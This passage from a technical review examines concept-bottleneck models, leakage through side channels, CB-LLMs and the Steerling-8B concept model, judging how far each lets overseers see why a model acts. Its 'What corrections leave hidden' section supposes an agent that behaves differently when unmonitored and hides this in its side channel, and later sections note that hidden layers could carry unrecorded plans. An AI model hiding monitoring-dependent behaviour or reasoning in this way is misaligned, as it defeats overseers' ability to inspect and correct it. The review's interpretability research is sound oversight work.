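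Debot and Marra point out that separation does not limit information unrelated to the concepts, which may be what an overseer most needs to see. Separation can also remove useful computation. In the XOR example, the two side-channel units depend entirely on the concepts, so complete separation would rule them out, and the linear readout would get at most three of the four cases right.

### The case for leakage

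The remedies so far aim to reduce information outside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of this information is necessary and that the usual objections are often too vague to test.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts will be inaccurate, and that few people will use it. Automatic labelling does not fully solve this, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. R denotes the part of the representation that stays unchanged when someone corrects the concepts.

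- Sufficiency: R contains all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Localization: the part that a correction does change carries the information that its concept contributes to the answer, so the correction can have its proper effect.

The training method adds one term to the loss, which is the task loss when every concept has its true value. With an ideal label predictor, the lowest value this term can reach is

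H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The data fix H(Y | C), so training can lower the term only by putting into R whatever the concepts leave out. This gives sufficiency.

Localization has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. The label predictor already receives the true value of each concept in a known place, so it should be easier to read it there than to learn a second copy elsewhere. In support, the paper reports an ordinary network trained with the extra term but without any loss that matched its units to concepts. The researcher set 22 of its units to the true concept values during training, as if they were concept variables. Their own outputs then came to track the concepts moderately well, with a ROC-AUC of 80.8%. (ROC-AUC is the chance that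 a unit scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.)

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 free units beside them, and the strict one had none.

| | Leaky model with the extra term | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
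| Overlap with a strict model's five largest weights | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5 |

The leaky model was far more accurate, recognised the concepts almost as well as the strict one, and responded better to corrections overall. The last row compares which inputs had the largest weights for each species. The leaky model agreed with the strict one about as closely as two strict models with different random seeds agreed with each other. Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who accept the strict model as interpretable by these measures shouldn't also accept the leaky one. Both give partial explanations when the concepts are incomplete, and the leaky model is more accurate.

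*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for the extra term. Correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 side-channel units trained without the term. Adding the term made the model respond to corrections about as well as a version with only 20 units.

Their design also updates the side channel when a concept is corrected, which most other designs don't do. It models the concepts and side channel as jointly Gaussian, so changing a concept shifts the expected values of the units correlated with it. If a concept and a unit both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the unit's by 1.6. The design uses this dependence to make the two paths consistent, whereas separation tries to remove it. On the bird data with 22 concepts, accuracy was 68.2%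 before correction and above 90% after every concept was corrected. A linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the corrected model was still using information from its side channel.

### What corrections leave hidden

The defence is strong when the aim is to let people improve a model's answers. A radiologist who corrects a concept wants a better diagnosis, and may not mind that the model also uses unnamed features. The evidence for benign leakage is much less relevant to an overseer who wants to know why a model acted, because unnamed features may be part of the reason.

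Zabounidis and colleagues gave their label predictor the true concepts throughout training, which is essentially the extra term that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Their unrestricted side channel still learned to identify birds without the concepts, even though the concept list was complete and the side channel did not need to duplicate it. So the preference for simple solutions does not reliably keep concept information out of the side channel. The intervention tests in the defence supply correct concepts, and a test that supplied another bird's concepts would be more revealing.

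The comparison of weights is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the five largest. Five concepts with weights of 1 could contribute 5 to a score, while 500 free units with weights of 0.1 could contribute 50 if the units had similar values and all pushed the score in the same direction. The difference in accuracy suggests that the free units matter a great deal. If disabling them left the leaky model no more accurate than the strict one, at least a quarter of its answers would change, and its independence score would be at most about 74%.

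Even if both conditions for benign leakage held perfectly, an overseer could not find every hidden reason by checking that a model responds well to corrections. Suppose an AI agent decides whether to send a file, with named concepts for the recipient, the file and the user's instructions. Suppose also that it learned in training to behave differently when monitored. Whether anyone is monitoring it is then relevant to the decision but missing from the concepts, so the extra term would push training to encode this information in the side channel. Correcting the recipient would still change the decision in the right way, and the leakage would count as benign, but the overseer would not see that the agent behaved differently when unmonitored.

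Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn spurious shortcuts and can make corrections unreliable on unfamiliar data, but sets shortcuts aside because they affect neural networks in general. This is reasonable in a debate about concept models, but an overseer hopes a prescribed representation will expose such hidden grounds for a decision. A strict model has an advantage here despite its lower accuracy. If it really passes on only the named concepts, its decision can depend on monitoring only through those concepts.

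*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that the extra term guards against harm only when someone corrects every concept. An overseer would more often correct one or two, and few studies have examined how this affects leaky models. The follow-up also proposes a method to prevent harm from such partial corrections.

Developers are unlikely to accept a loss of 26 percentage points in accuracy, so the realistic alternative to a leaky model may be one with no named concepts. An overseer could still get some protection by running a leaky model in both of the modes that Debot and Marra describe and reviewing the decisions where the two modes give different results. This would identify individual cases where the side channel changed the outcome, but it wouldn't explain what the side channel contained. On the bird task with 22 concepts,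 the comparison would probably flag at least one decision in four.

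## Concept bottlenecks added to language models

A concept bottleneck works best when there are few possible answers. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 entries, and no short list of concepts could determine that choice. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs, both called CB-LLMs, one for classifying text and one for generating it. The classifier makes every prediction from named concepts. The generator also has a side channel, and training is meant to remove information about the concepts from that channel.

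### Classifying text through hundreds of concepts

Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list features typical of each class in a data set. For negative Yelp reviews, the features included "overpriced" and "unappetizing food". They ended up with 208 concepts for SST2 (film reviews), 248 for YelpP (reviews of businesses), 216 for AG News (four news topics) and 476 for DBpedia (descriptions of things in 14 categories).

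A sentence-embedding model then labelled the texts. It turned each text and each concept into a vector and used their dot product as the concept's score for that text. This took about 1.6 hours for 560,000 texts, while Llama 3 8B needed more than eight hours to label 1,000.

The scores were often wrong, so Sun and colleagues corrected them using the class labels. They set a score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's. They trained RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, to reproduce the corrected scores in a concept layer. They then fitted a linear readout with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

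| Model | SST2 | YelpP | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, original scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concepts, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction closes nearly the whole gap, but the corrected labels contain part of the answer, as the class-based bird labels described earlier do. Suppose a customer calls a restaurant overpriced and still gives it five stars. The corrected score for "overpriced" is zero, because that concept belongs to the negative class. The neuron learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". A leakage score that treated the corrected labels as the truth would not count this as leakage.

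Some neurons' names also fit only loosely. The film-review neuron for "clever and unexpected humor" responded strongly to a sentence mocking a film for its crude slapstick. Crowdworkers rated how well the names matched the examples at 4.12 out of 5 on average, but only 3.47 on SST2, the same score as an earlier method.

Because the readout is linear, a person can delete a concept and know exactly how the class scores will change. Suppose "amazing flavors" adds 0.8 to a review's score for "positive", "generous portion sizes" adds 0.5 and "overpriced" subtracts 1.6. The total is −0.3, so the review is classified as negative. Deleting "overpriced" raises the total to 1.3, which makes it positive. When Sun and colleagues deleted the "overpriced" concept, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of them clearly described something as overpriced.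 The predictions evidently depended on the concept's neuron, but the other 21% suggest that it may also respond to things other than overpricing.

### Generating text with a side channel

For generation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with two parallel layers after its last hidden state. One has a neuron for each concept, with values c, and the other has unlabelled neurons, with values u. The scores for the next token are

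scores = W₁c + W₂u + b

The concepts were the classes of each data set: two each for SST2 and YelpP, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia. Four concept neurons can contribute only four independent patterns of scores over the vocabulary, so the unlabelled layer has to mostly determine which words the model chooses.

The next-token loss does not discourage the unlabelled layer from encoding the topic, which should be left to the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer's output, u. At the same time, the unlabelled layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities p equal by minimising the sum of p × ln p. With four news topics, this sum is −0.17 when the classifier gives one topic 97% and the others 1% each, and it reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every topic gets 25%. The full loss also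 includes the next-token loss, a concept loss, the classifier's own loss and a penalty on the concept neurons' output weights. The classifier is removed after training.

To test control, the researchers set the target concept's neuron to 100 and the other concept neurons to zero. The model then wrote 100 tokens without a prompt, and a separate classifier judged whether the text matched the target.

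| Measure | SST2 | YelpP | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, CB-LLM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, ordinary Llama | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Successful steering, CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Successful steering, no adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity of text, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of text, no adversary | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
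| Perplexity of text, ordinary Llama | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversary made steering much more reliable. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random, which slightly understates how well it worked, since chance would be 25% on AG News and about 7% on DBpedia. Bing and Shao (2026) reproduced the 95% result on YelpP in *The Illusion of Control*.

Setting a neuron to 100 reveals little about how much the model ordinarily relies on it. If the "sports" neuron has a weight of 0.05 on the word "goal", a value of 100 adds 5 to that word's score and multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 150. A value of 1 raises the same odds by only 5%. A model could therefore be easy to steer even if it takes the topic mostly from its unlabelled layer. A better test would be to replace the concept values with those from another text, as Zabounidis and colleagues did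 with birds.

The effect on fluency is harder to judge. It was measured by the perplexity of the generated text under the original Llama 3 8B, where higher values mean less predictable text. Perplexity roughly doubled on YelpP. With Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B included, the concept versions had higher perplexity than the ordinary models in 10 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues still regard the differences as unimportant because garbled text can have a perplexity of about 500. This measure favors bland text, so it cannot show how much worse a model has become at predicting text written by people.

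### Four neurons for toxicity

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot from Llama 3 8B with four concept neurons. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and two steer the response to be benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its responses followed the chosen setting 91.4% of the time.

This is useful for moderation, but anyone who can set the neurons can also ask for a toxic response. The detection neurons describe the request, which an overseer can already read. Neither the detection neurons nor the response neurons would reveal, for example, that the model was giving deliberately bad advice in polite language.

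### What the adversary guarantees

The adversarial step offers no formal guarantee. If training worked perfectly, no linear classifier could predict the concept from the unlabelled layer better than it could by ignoring the layer and using only how often each concept occurs. But poor performance by one adversary does not show that training has reached that point.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a representation can still contain information that adversarial training appears to have removed. They trained small networks to classify tweets while preventing an adversary from predicting the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation. In one case the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same representations,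 reached 56.0%. In another setting, the new classifier reached 63.1%. They concluded that developers should not rely on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the contest with a direct calculation that guarantees linear erasure. Even that may not be enough in a language model, as Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved. Their argument can be adapted to two news topics and an unlabelled layer with two neurons:

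| Topic | Unlabelled values | Favoured word | Word's score vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | (1, 1) | goal | (3, 3) |
| Sports | (−1, −1) | referee | (−3, −3) |
| Business | (1, −1) | profit | (3, −3) |
| Business | (−1, 1) | shares | (−3, 3) |

If the four cases are equally common, a linear classifier minimizes its loss by giving each topic a probability of 50% every time. The adversarial loss is therefore at its minimum, just as it would be if the topic information had been removed. But at (1, 1) the scores for the four words are 6, −6, 0 and 0, so "goal" gets a probability of 99.5%. The model always picks a word that suits the topic without using the concept neurons. It can do this because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation.

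A nonlinear adversary could catch this pattern, but it might miss others. The strictest target is zero mutual information between the unlabelled layer and the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that this is not always possible, and that achieving it limits how much other information can remain. The loss of other information could be severe for news topics, because many words in a match report suggest sport.

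Removing the listed concepts from a side channel leaves other information there, as do other ways of separating the two. An AG News model can therefore still use its unlabelled layer for tone, factual claims or anything resembling a plan.

A concept readout can also look right but have no corresponding effect on the output. Bing and Shao extended the CB-LLM idea to control four attributes of a review at once, with 32 numbers for each attribute. They searched for values that the model's concept classifiers would label with the desired attributes. They found them, but the generated text matched the attributes only 41% to 47% of the time (chance was about 42.5%). On the two models where they measured it, these values were three to seven times farther from the training data than values that worked. Predicting typical values from the desired attributes instead raised accuracy to between 55% and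 76%, even on a combination absent from training. An overseer should therefore be wary of a concept readout when the values behind it are unlike those seen in training.

### Backpacks: fixed vectors with meanings left open

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, put structure into the whole output calculation without naming any concepts beforehand. Their model learns 16 "sense vectors" for each token in its vocabulary, and these stay the same in every context. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

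o = Σ αⱼₗ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of word xⱼ, and αⱼₗ is its non-negative weight. A transformer calculates the weights from the whole text. The model then scores each possible next word by its dot product with o, so a given sense vector always favours the same words, and its weight determines how strongly.

People have to work out what each vector means from the words it makes more likely. For "science", one vector makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely, another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". For many job titles, vector 10 carried gender stereotypes. In simple prompts such as "My CEO said that", the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Removing vector 10 reduced this ratio to 2.88, and adjusting its strength separately for each job reduced it to 2.16.

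A Backpack needed 37% more parameters than an ordinary transformer (170 million against 124 million) to reach about the same perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages (20.1 against 20.2). It also took longer to converge and scored lower on BLiMP, a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%), but higher on LAMBADA, which tests predictions that depend on distant context (37.5% against 34.9%). The Backpack's performance depended on having several vectors per word. In shorter runs of a smaller model, perplexity was 38.6 with one vector per word and 26.0 with 16.

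A Backpack has no side channel around the sense vectors, but an ordinary transformer computes their weights. An overseer can see which senses made a word more likely without learning why they were weighted that way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex network with enough independent sense vectors could ignore their apparent meanings and treat them as arbitrary coordinates. They say Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

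### From found to designed

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like tokenization or attention, instead of looking for them after training. Shani sorts existing methods by where their concepts come from (the model itself or an outside source such as a knowledge graph) and by whether they enter through the training objective, the architecture, text generation or later analysis. The paper does not recommend a particular design.

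Shani places CB-LLMs among architectures with model-derived concepts, which is debatable because ChatGPT supplied the concepts for classification and existing data sets supplied those for generation. The source of the concepts matters for oversight because those chosen by people are easier to name but may fit the model's computation less well than those it develops itself. Shani warns that fixing the list of concepts too early could erase useful distinctions, and leaves open whether scale would ease this trade-off.

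Making a model's concepts explicit does not ensure that they combine by reusable rules, as human concepts do. Researchers also still lack a way to distinguish a concept that a model represents from one that merely correlates with a label. Shani suggests checking whether concepts persist when the random seed changes. Researchers also have no common benchmark for comparing the different kinds of design.

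The CB-LLM experiments leave open how well the method would work with more concepts. Their generators had at most 14, and each text belonged to exactly one class. With a broader vocabulary, many concepts would need to be active together, often for only part of a text, and the adversary would have to remove information about all of them from the unlabelled layer without damaging the model's language. Pretraining with tens of thousands of concepts, as Guide Labs did for Steerling-8B, could show whether a larger vocabulary lets a model rely less on the unlabelled layer.

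Requiring predictions to pass through concepts may still reduce performance. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) describes a method that draws concepts from several layers of a model and names them once training is finished. The method was competitive with CB-LLMs on AG News, which has only four possible answers. But when a Qwen language model had to fill in a missing verb from its full vocabulary, a matched version without concepts ranked the words better.

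Gao and colleagues note that larger versions of interpretable designs may also need more memory and be less stable to train. They recommend stress-testing these designs with tools developed for ordinary models. For a CB-LLM, a good first test would be to train a new nonlinear probe on the unlabelled layer to see how much concept information the adversary had missed.

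## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to predict through concepts

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs trained from the start with a layer of named concepts. It has 33,732 named concepts and about 100,000 unnamed ones, which it learned to use while training on 1.35 trillion tokens. The CB-LLM generators had at most 14 concepts, which Sun and colleagues added to an already trained model. Guide Labs released Steerling's weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues later explained in detail how they built and tested it.

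### Labelling a trillion tokens

There was too much text to annotate by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline called Atlas. It first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens each. A language model gave every chunk short tags for its topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.

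They then trained a smaller model to predict the concepts in any chunk and ran it over about 11 billion chunks, so the labels Steerling learned from are predictions. A language model rated how clearly the predicted concepts were present in new text, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94, just under "moderately present". The same model had written the tags and named the clusters, but human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than its own on matched samples of tags and concepts.

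People recognise many of the concepts. In one test, nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called the list incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by people scored 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results are evidence that the names describe groups of text, but neither test examined what Steerling's own variable for a concept encodes.

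Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary mostly covers the topics of text segments, which is a more serious limitation for oversight. About 33,600 of the labels describe the content of a text, such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine. Another 80 or so describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 are what Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant. An overseer looking for a plan or an intention would have very few named concepts to check.

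### The last hidden state as a sum

Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training, a mask token replaces a random share of the text, and the model predicts the missing tokens. It writes 64 tokens at a time, filling in the position it is most confident about first. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model learns to treat the mask as missing information, so they can measure a prompt token's influence by comparing that token with the mask.

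The concept module comes after the last of the model's 32 layers. At each position, it splits the hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept. The weights, called activations, lie between 0 and 1. The unknown part û is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model develops without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

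A token's score is the dot product of h with the token's own vector w, so it splits in the same way:

score = k̂·w + û·w + ε·w

Suppose "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.9, and its vector has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "olive". The concept then adds 1.8 to the score for "olive". The full score is exactly the sum of every concept's contribution and the residual's.

The residual is defined as the amount needed to make the sum correct, so the equation would hold even if the concept vectors were random. Training therefore has to make the split informative. As Madsen and colleagues note, the three parts together are identical to the original hidden state, so the module does not change the model's predictions when all three are in place. Anyone who edits a concept also has to keep the residual at its old value, because recalculating it would exactly cancel the edit.

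The split is not unique either. There are more than eight known concepts for each of the 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and many different combinations could produce the same hidden state. Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. This saves an overseer from having to search for the vectors, but it does not stop them from overlapping. The unknown concepts are far more crowded because, to save memory, the designers built all 101,196 of these concepts' vectors from the same 256 learned vectors. As a result, û can vary in at most 256 independent directions.

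An earlier version of the module had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that models with and without this module performed almost equally well. When Madsen and colleagues later removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They judged the loss of capability too large and kept the residual. The limit of 256 directions may explain part of this loss, since without a residual only the known concepts could supply anything outside those directions.

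### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss is the usual penalty for predicting the masked tokens badly, applied to the concept module's output.

The concept loss compares the known activations with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk without indicating where in the chunk the concept appears, so the loss first calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once among the masked tokens:

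1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at those tokens. An activation of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens already gives a probability of 63%, so an absent concept has to stay very close to zero throughout. The loss then penalises the difference between this probability and the label, averaged over all 33,732 concepts.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the correct known concepts leave out. The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts do not duplicate the known ones. In pretraining, these two losses updated only the part of the module that predicts unknown concepts, not the 32 layers that produce the hidden state.

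The module's predictions are unreliable at first, so training begins by replacing them with correct values. It replaces k̂ with the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts, and û with h minus that sum. The two replacements add up to exactly h whatever the labels are, so the model can start learning much as it would without any concepts. During pretraining, the replacement rate fell to 50% for both k̂ and û. In mid-training, the final 150 billion tokens, replacement stopped immediately for û and gradually for k̂.

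The substitution was also meant to limit leakage, because the language-modelling loss can push the predicted activations to carry information that their names don't describe. In a small trial, lowering the substitution rate to zero during pretraining left the model's predictions about as accurate, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well (about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7). The substitution still had to end in mid-training, because no correct labels are available when people use the model. Unlike in the trial, the concept vectors still matched their names well afterwards, scoring 3.77.

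The balance between the losses still allows a lot of leakage. The four losses have equal weight, but the concept loss ended at about 0.002 and the language-modelling loss on new text was about 2.7. A change that made the concept loss 10% worse would therefore lower the total loss if it improved the language-modelling loss by one part in ten thousand. This imbalance resembles the joint training of concept bottlenecks with a small λ, where leakage was severe.

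### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training procedure satisfies five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | In Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help compute the output | True at the output step |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it | Exact for edits to the final sum |
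| Validity | Training covered the kinds of edits the explanation relies on | Concept injection covered only from mid-training |
| Interpretation | The descriptions match what the variables encode | Tested only indirectly |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | 87.6%, including unknown concepts |

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the other two concern meaning. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. The causal conditions would hold because the variable's contribution to each score would be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They therefore class leakage as a failure of interpretation. The unknown concepts do not satisfy the interpretation condition until someone works out what they mean, so a coverage figure that includes them does not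 show how much of a prediction people can understand.

The guarantee covers only specified questions about the output, and Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling on the company's website as "not a fully transparent model". This limitation is important because the module reads only the final hidden state, which an ordinary transformer computes in 32 unconstrained layers. Those layers could carry out several steps of unwritten reasoning before producing a state that the module labels "organic chemistry".

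Information can also pass from one position to another without going through the module. The model generates each new block of text using information that its layers stored about earlier blocks before the module was applied. A plan formed during one sentence could therefore affect the next even if no concept recorded it.

### Does the penalty grow with scale?

To measure the loss of capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same data. One was autoregressive, predicting each token from those before it, and another used Steerling's form of diffusion. The other two added the concept module to each of these designs. The main networks ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. At each of four compute budgets, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve showing how that loss falls as compute increases.

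| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Estimated lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times more compute reduces the loss by about 13% with an exponent of −0.060 and by about 15% with −0.070. The concept library was the same size in every model and was far too large for the smallest ones, so Madsen and colleagues do not conclude that models with concepts improve faster and will eventually overtake ordinary ones, even though the table, taken literally, suggests this.

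In a model whose main network has about 10 million parameters, the concept module accounts for roughly 89% of all parameters and, by the paper's formula, about two thirds of the compute. At 8 billion parameters, the module's share of parameters is only about 4%. The smallest models with concepts therefore have unusually high losses for their compute, and this effect shrinks as the models grow. As a result, the concept models can improve faster with size and still be worse than ordinary models. For example, if loss fell from 4.0 to 3.5 in ordinary models as they grew, and from 4.4 to 3.6 in concept models, the concept models would have the steeper curve but a higher loss at every size.

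The intervals on the loss exponents are narrow, at most 0.004 either way, but they reflect only the scatter of the results around the fitted curves, not this bias. The estimates of the lowest possible loss are much less certain, and for diffusion with concepts the interval is too wide to be of much use.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed penalty instead of one that grows with scale. The results are encouraging, but the evidence for a fixed penalty is weaker than they suggest. They say the sweep covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list differ by a factor of about 17 for ordinary models and 31 for models with concepts. Over that range, the shrinking handicap could hide a penalty that grows slowly. They also did not train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on Steerling's data for comparison, so nobody has directly measured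 the penalty at full size.

The fitted curve predicted Steerling's loss fairly well from much smaller models. It predicted 2.61 and the measured loss was 2.72, which corresponds to a perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. A simpler curve, with no term for the lowest possible loss, predicted 2.25. Developers could use this method to plan larger models with concepts, but it does not measure how good Steerling would have been without them.

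### Comparison with other open models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% |
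| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% |

The six competitors average 57.8%, so Steerling's score is about 11% lower, which fits the claim that it comes within roughly 10% of them. But Steerling narrowly beats the two weakest models and trails the other four by 8 to 16 percentage points. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also uses masked diffusion, scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. All six competitors date from early 2025 or before, so the table is weak evidence of how an interpretable model would compare with current ones.

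Some of Steerling's deficit comes from ordinary training mistakes. Pretraining masked a growing share of the text, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on grade-school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%. A better-planned run with the same concept module might therefore have come closer to the competitors.

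### How much of a prediction comes from named concepts?

Guide Labs' main evidence that Steerling uses its concepts is a measure called concept contribution. It adds the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts to a token's score, then divides by the total including the residual:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B's average concept contribution after mid-training was 0.876. If the known concepts contribute 0.2 to a score, the unknown concepts 3.0 and the residual 0.4, the concept contribution is 3.2/3.6, or 0.89, even though the known concepts supply less than 6% of the total. Steerling's average could be this high even if the known concepts contributed that little to most of its predictions.

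Madsen and colleagues do not report the share that comes from known concepts alone. In a trial on a smaller model, they replaced the compressed vectors for the unknown concepts with full-sized ones. Concept contribution rose from about 0.80 to 0.90, but the known concepts' match with their names did not change. The measure can therefore rise substantially without any improvement in what people can read.

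Using absolute values can also make concept contribution misleading. If the known part contributes 4, the unknown part −4 and the residual 1, concept contribution is again 0.89, although the two concept parts cancel and the residual supplies the entire score. A contribution that is the same for every possible next token would also count, even though it doesn't affect the model's choice.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, and presents this as a sign that the predictions do not depend on a hidden side channel. The test shows that the residual matters little for those tasks, but it left in place the unknown concepts, which are themselves an unlabelled side channel. Removing both, so that only the named concepts remain, would be more informative. So would swapping in the named concepts from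 a different text, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with photographs of birds. The model's weights are public, so outside researchers could run either test.

People can sometimes name the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and typing errors. These concepts were part of Steerling's training, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are fitted later to approximate a model's hidden states.

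### Does Steerling detect the right concepts?

The concept loss of 0.002 looks impressively low, but this is mostly because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. Consider a guess that ignores the text and gives all 33,732 concepts the same small probability p, equal to the average share of concepts that apply. Its loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The result depends on how many labels a typical chunk has. The concepts derived from the original tags come to about 4.2 per chunk, which gives a loss of 0.0012. The model that labelled the training data predicted about 8.3 per chunk on its test set, which gives 0.0023.

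The higher figure is probably the better comparison, since Steerling trained on predicted labels, although the test set contained more rare concepts than ordinary text does. Steerling's 0.002 is rounded from a value between 0.0015 and 0.0025, so its loss could be anywhere from about a third lower than the guess's to slightly higher. A guess that also used the frequency of each concept would have a lower loss still. Detecting concepts in partly masked text is hard, but a loss of 0.002 is not in itself evidence that Steerling succeeds.

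Guide Labs provides better evidence in its release post, where it reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The model clearly learns to recognise concepts, but the list is so long that it still makes many errors. If the figure covers all pairs of concepts and chunks, then on average 3.8% of the absent concepts, or about 1,280, score higher than a concept that is present. Some concepts are much harder to detect than others, so the typical number may be much lower.

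For a different measure, called "known concept alignment", a language model rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit, with some noise. Nothing in pretraining directly rewarded this match, so it is one of the more impressive results. But the measure tests only how an active concept affects the output, not what activates it. A variable named "sports" could favour words such as "goal" and "referee" while its exact activation also depended on the writer's gender.

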